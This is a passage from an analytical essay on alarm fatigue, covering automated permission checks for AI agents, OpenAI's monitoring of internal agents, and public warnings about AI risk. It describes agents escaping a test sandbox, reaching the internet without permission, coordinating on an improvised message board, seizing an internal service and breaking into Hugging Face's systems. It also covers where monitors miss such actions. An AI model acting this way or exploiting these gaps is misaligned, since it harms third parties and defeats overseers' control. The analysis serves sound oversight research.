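Here too, most alarms may be false because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the check would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. A person who received all those alarms might soon start to ignore them. But the agent receives them, and it usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user hears about a block only when the agent asks her, or when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, after which manual prompts return. False alarms therefore take up little human attention, and the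 prompts that do reach a person should concern danger more often than before.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in the automatic mode than under the previous default. That is a large reduction in workload, but nobody seems to have measured whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. A developer could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

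In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The check has to infer what the user meant from her messages, which she could simply confirm. This suggests that software could decide whether an action is destructive and then ask the user whether she wanted it.

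*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested the check on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope of the action was not. The miss rate was significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the check did not cover file edits. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result does not estimate how often the check fails in everyday use. It suggests that the 89% figure from the experiment with clearly dangerous commands is too optimistic for unclear ones.

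Users may also rely on the check too much. Someone who trusts a silent check may not be looking at all, and so may miss a mistake they could have noticed while approving actions by hand. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully reviews every action. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October it said it would extend the automatic mode, as the default for new sessions, to most of its Claude apps.

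### How many monitoring flags reach people

AI developers also monitor their own agents, including ones the public never uses. Software scans the records of an agent's work and flags anything worrying for a person to review. The reviewer's job is much like a security analyst's, except that the alerts are about the company's own software instead of a possible intruder.

According to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK, the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to human reviewers, and none triggered the highest level except in tests. That is about seven alerts a day for the whole company, far fewer than a security operations center receives. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, so reviewers had some true alarms to find.

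These figures show that monitoring on this scale need not overload people, but not how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, but employees are most likely to notice the obvious cases. The company did not say how many of the 1,000 alerts were real problems, which would show whether reviewers have reason to trust the alerts.

### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

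In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, which describes one early observation by staff and three alerts:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What staff did |
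|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and tightened access; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
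| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated, stopped the evaluation and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Staff investigated all three alerts, and twice before the intrusion they let the evaluations continue or resume. The July 19 alert came six days after the intrusion ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also described missed signs. According to OpenAI, however, staff saw the signs but did not recognize what they meant.

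That doesn't rule out alarm fatigue. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its on-call staff were handling in June, how many of those had proved harmless, or why staff thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that an evaluation of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Once responders had traced the scan to such an evaluation, they had a harmless explanation for it, as the supervisor at Three Mile Island had for the hot pipe. In security terms, they would have mistaken a true alarm for a benign trigger.

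Poor communication, which fewer alerts would not have fixed, also seems to have mattered. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders came across it in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of its existence or significance in early July.

No outside investigator has checked this account of how staff handled the alerts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered what the agents did but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, but it did not report whether any alerts had gone unread in those cases.

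OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research runs like the one that led to the intrusion. The low number of alerts from coding sessions was therefore no evidence about the research runs.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this new rule, the staff who decided in June that they had no need to stop the run would have needed conclusive evidence to let it continue.

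The new rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one can interrupt a costly experiment. Staff could come under pressure to declare alerts false quickly or to raise the threshold, just as FireEye's customers turned off automatic deletion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But this is a single case that the company had already studied in detail, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false pages the system produces in an ordinary week.

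## Public warnings about AI hazards

Critics say that people who warn the public about AI have already raised too many false alarms. OpenAI's monitoring alerts went to trained staff who could trace each one to its source, but public warnings reach millions of people who can't check them. Many of these warnings concern events that have never happened, such as AI systems escaping human control or killing everyone.

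### The cry-wolf charge

Spelled out in full, the charge has four steps:

1. Earlier warnings about AI proved false.
2. The public noticed.
3. People came to trust those who give the warnings less.
4. People will therefore ignore later warnings, including a true one.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British AI-critical campaign Pull the Plug, lists years of alarms from the technology industry about job losses, imminent risks and loss of control. "None of that has come to pass," he writes, and he thinks people are growing suspicious of the claims. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, argues that people whose leaders constantly lie to them lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had already said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because companies kept releasing new systems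 and the world did not end.

Some critics complain that the warnings were wrong, and some that they were insincere. Mint's *AI doomsaying* suggests that AI companies welcome frightening stories because they advertise the technology's power shortly before the companies sell shares to the public. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that talk of extinction is very bad marketing because it invites hearings and pauses. OpenAI delayed its plans for a public listing after the warnings of September 2026, according to Kokal's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*. That fits Big Technology's argument better, although the delay may have had other causes. Insincerity would damage trust even if the warnings came true, so accurate predictions would not answer that complaint.

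### What the warnings claimed

The first step of the charge depends on what people actually predicted, and for when:

| Warning | Claim | Date or condition | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, February 2019 | People could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | None | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
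| Open letter, March 2023 | Developers should pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months, starting at once | Developers did not pause, and no catastrophe followed |
| Statement by scientists and executives, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | Humanity has survived, and AI agents have broken into real computer systems |
| OpenAI's "High" ratings, 2025 and 2026 | Certain models might make severe harm easier to cause | If people misuse a model without safeguards | OpenAI released the models with safeguards |
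| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model could open up new routes to severe harm | If people misuse a model without safeguards | OpenAI limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Not yet due |
| Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | The industry should slow development | Now | President Trump pushed back against a slowdown |

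None of these warnings predicted a disaster for a date that has since passed without one. The first step of the charge is therefore weak if it means that prominent warnings made predictions that failed. But the public mostly sees warnings as headlines, which can be much less cautious than the original statements.

GPT-2 is the clearest example. In 2019 OpenAI called its staged release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. People remember the headline *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, which surprisetalk (2026) reposted on a programmers' forum in April. One reader there wanted a compilation of such moments from OpenAI. When AbuAssar (2026) posted *GPT-2* in June, another reader thought that caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent text generators would do, but that the warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model were a marketing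 gimmick. OpenAI's fear of misuse was reasonable for the technology but premature for GPT-2.

A call for regulation can also sound like a failed prediction. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause to allow time for planning. According to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, some signatories said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but asking for a pause is not predicting a disaster within six months. Some proposals did invite ridicule. In 2023 The Future Society, another nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models whose training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, although Meta had probably already released a model above that level. Such a rule leads people to expect danger from models they use every day without trouble.

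OpenAI's "High" ratings are a different case, because the company expected some of them to be false alarms. It gave the rating as a precaution to ChatGPT agent for biology in July 2025 and to GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking in February 2026. OpenAI gives such precautionary ratings when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, even if it has not demonstrated one. They are not predictions of disaster, so the absence of a disaster does not make them wrong.

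Jones's list also contains a warning that has partly come true. He includes loss of control among the things that have not happened, but he wrote in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hubinger was warning of something far worse, and staff did regain control, but people had warned for years that agents might act outside their instructions, and some now have.

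### When nothing happens

If a disaster doesn't occur after a warning, the warning may have been false. But people may also have prevented the disaster by heeding the warning, the warning may have depended on a condition that nobody met, or it may be too early for the disaster to have happened.

The year-2000 computer problem shows how a warning that people acted on can later look like a false alarm. Many programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that banks, power grids and other services would fail. Programmers spent years correcting the code, governments spent billions, and a UN-backed center tracked each country's preparations. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

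Skeptics of the Y2K warnings had some grounds for doubt, since countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders of the effort can answer that those countries used software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. People still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, even though the fault was known, the date was fixed and there were nearly 200 countries to compare. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that when people act on a correct warning, they prevent the harm that would have confirmed it, so less informed observers count the warning as false.

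AI warnings are hard to score because they set no fixed date for the harm, and nobody can observe what would have happened without precautions. If OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities and no severe attack follows, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Outsiders could learn more by testing the unrestricted model than by waiting. Warnings about what a model can do now are easier to check because testers don't need a disaster to confirm them.

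Low probabilities add another difficulty. Suppose a listener is undecided between Hubinger, who puts the chance of disaster within ten years at 10%, and a skeptic who puts it at zero. With *p* for the probability in the warning, a quiet decade changes the odds that the warner is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *p*).

Hubinger gave a probability of 10%, so a listener who began 50% confident that he was right should still be about 47% confident after a quiet decade. About 22 independent warnings of this kind would have to come to nothing before the odds fell to a tenth of where they started. If he had said 90%, a single quiet decade would cut the listener's confidence from 50% to 9%. People who give high probabilities or near dates therefore risk far more of their credibility than those who give low probabilities or distant dates, which is fair because their claims are stronger.

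Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct warning of human extinction, so whenever anyone checks, the warning will look either false or not yet due. The only way to judge people who give such warnings is by their other predictions, including those about less severe events they expect first, such as AI agents deceiving their developers or copying themselves to other computers.

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk and blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, argues in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that many false alarms are a sign of good judgment when the stakes are high. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms for each attack prevented. Bolton and Katok used this rule for answering alarms as the benchmark in their game. Grace worries that people who see real risks stay silent because they think they have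 only one chance to raise the alarm.

A reply to *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that the original overlooks how the shepherd's stakes differ from his neighbors'. The shepherd may lose a hundred times as much from an attack as from a false alarm, but his neighbors, who have to run up the hill, may gain only ten times as much from stopping an attack as they lose by making the trip. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he should call and they should stay at home. If he calls at those odds, they learn not to come. The same conflict arises with AI. Researchers who ask for a pause may think it a small sacrifice compared with extinction, while a company would lose revenue and a government might fear falling behind China. These listeners could refuse to act even if they trusted the researchers completely, so a refusal doesn't prove a cry-wolf effect.

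### Whether the public stopped listening

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race (YouGov, 2023). It asked 1,989 adults the same question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the figures for 2025.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
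|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Distrust, habituation or a drop in news coverage could each explain the ten-point fall in concern by the end of 2024. The cry-wolf charge predicts distrust, because people had heard a burst of warnings in 2023 and nothing terrible had happened. But distrust would probably have lasted longer, since people had no new evidence that the warnings were accurate, and concern had nearly recovered by the middle of 2025. The six-point rise that spring is barely larger than chance could explain, because each survey has a margin of error of about four points.

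The question is ambiguous, since people may be "concerned" because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. In 2023 YouGov repeated the poll with more neutral wording and got almost the same answer, but AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction that worried people.

Concern was high after the events of 2026, and most of the increase that YouGov found was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If false alarms had taught the public to ignore warnings, concern should have stayed flat among liberals too. Conservatives may have discounted the new warnings because of the old ones, but they may also have followed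 President Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Other pollsters asked different questions that autumn, and their results ranged widely:

- In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults on September 13–15, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% favored a pause in development, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).
- In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned about future AI threatening human survival.
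- In a poll that AP-NORC released on October 8, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In a poll that ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published later in October, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

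These figures can't be combined into a trend, because being concerned about a risk is a much weaker claim than calling the risk high. The effect of the warnings also can't be separated from that of the incidents, because the Hugging Face break-in became public only about two months before the most dramatic warnings. One comparison suggests that neither changed people's general view of AI much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the incidents and warnings.

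In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. This doesn't show that warnings have lowered trust, because the pollsters did not ask whether trust had fallen, or why. People may distrust executives over jobs, data centers or their wealth. In Ripberger's surveys about tornadoes, people who trusted the National Weather Service less were less likely to say they would respond to a warning. With AI, distrust may instead lead people to take warnings more seriously, because a person who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to believe that their products are dangerous. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

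Almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest the public has not stopped listening.

The evidence for steps two to four is thin, at least for the general public. Officials and company directors matter more, because individuals can't take shelter from a dangerous AI system and only governments and companies can slow development. None of these polls covered these decision-makers, and a national survey would not show it if a few hundred of them had grown tired of warnings.

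### An experiment with alarming headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how warnings about AI affect readers, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

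The researchers wanted to test another common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, made a similar complaint in September 2026. He wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026).

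People who read about catastrophic risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of significance after correction, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In every condition, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

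The result counts modestly against the cry-wolf charge as well. These participants had lived through the warnings of 2023, and new ones still affected them. But each person saw all the headlines in one sitting and answered straight away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect fades with repetition, as attention to security warnings did for Vance's participants, or whether people respond less once they learn that a hazard they were warned about didn't occur. The finding also leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

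### The worry that no alarm will ever be clear enough

Some people who fear AI have the opposite worry, that no signal will ever persuade everyone to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described this worry in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" describes a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Each student looked to the others to judge whether the smoke was serious, and the others seemed calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm mainly lets people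 leave without looking foolish, since they can already see from the smoke that there may be a fire. He expected no such signal for AI. Researchers would see one advance after another, each with a possible innocent explanation, and experts have often thought an invention was decades away shortly before someone built it.

In her reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Grace doubted that people need one agreed signal before they act, since societies have responded to other dangers as evidence built up. She also thought that embarrassment about seeming afraid holds people back, but that they can overcome it without waiting for an alarm.

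The events of 2026 partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after the Hugging Face intrusion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew over 25 million views. Many people were evidently willing to speak and worry without an official alarm, as Grace would expect. But people disagreed about whether the intrusion was a glimpse of something much worse or an ordinary security failure, and the president objected to slowing down. Yudkowsky predicted something close to this, with one side regarding an event as the alarm and the other regarding it as smoke.

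The public can hear hundreds of warnings about AI, which risks distrust and habituation, and still never get one that everybody accepts. More warnings of the same kind would increase those risks without creating agreement. A signal that people agreed on in advance might help with both problems.

### Proposals for better warnings

Grace proposes recording and scoring the predictions that people and movements make, instead of denouncing anyone whose warning is not followed by a disaster. The record would have to include probabilities. If a group gave a hundred separate warnings at 10% each and ten came true, its probabilities would have been accurate, even though 90 of the warnings were false. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested such scoring in forecasting tournaments on world events, and some forecasters consistently did better than others. But most of those questions resolved within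 about a year. Nobody has shown that the same scores identify who is right about a danger decades away, or that the public responds better to a warner with a good record.

Warnings can be scored for accuracy only if they give dates and conditions, and people who issue warnings have a reason to avoid both. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* wrote that giving no timetable is the safest way to keep one's credibility, and another answered that people then treat the forecaster as useless. Some advocates of AI safety want warnings to stress uncertainty and to present regulation as protection against a possible disaster, not a certain one. Others reply that hedging every message makes it very hard to get urgent political action. The closest experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn's study of decisions about icy roads, supports stating the odds, but its participants made the same small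 decision many times, so the result may not apply to AI hazards.

Weather services and control rooms are models for warning scales with a few levels and one stated action for each. OpenAI's ratings partly follow this pattern. Under its rules, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. But those actions are for the company's staff, and the public has nothing in particular to do when a model is rated "Critical". The Britons who used AI less chose that response themselves, and it does little to reduce the danger they had heard about. A public scale would need to name who should act at each level, for example a regulator that must inspect a model before its developer continues training.

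It would also help if someone other than the developer set the level. One reader of the AbuAssar thread asked what a company could publish that people would accept as sincere, and another replied that doing so was almost impossible. An independent body would have no product to promote, though, like the makers of heart monitors, it would have reason to err on the side of caution.

Each tornado warning expires at a set time, but AI warnings usually fade from the news without being withdrawn. OpenAI in effect withdrew its warning about GPT-2 when it released the full model in November 2019, but the withdrawal got far less attention than the warning had, and people still cite the original headline. If AI warnings had expiry dates, their authors would have to renew them with fresh evidence or explain why the danger had passed.

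None of these proposals has been tested directly on AI warnings. Researchers could do this at little expense by adapting Hoes and Gilardi's method. They could show every participant an earlier warning whose predicted harm did not occur, tell some of them that its author had withdrawn it and why, and then measure how seriously each group took a new warning. Running the same experiment with legislators' staff would be harder, but it would cover the people whose response matters most.
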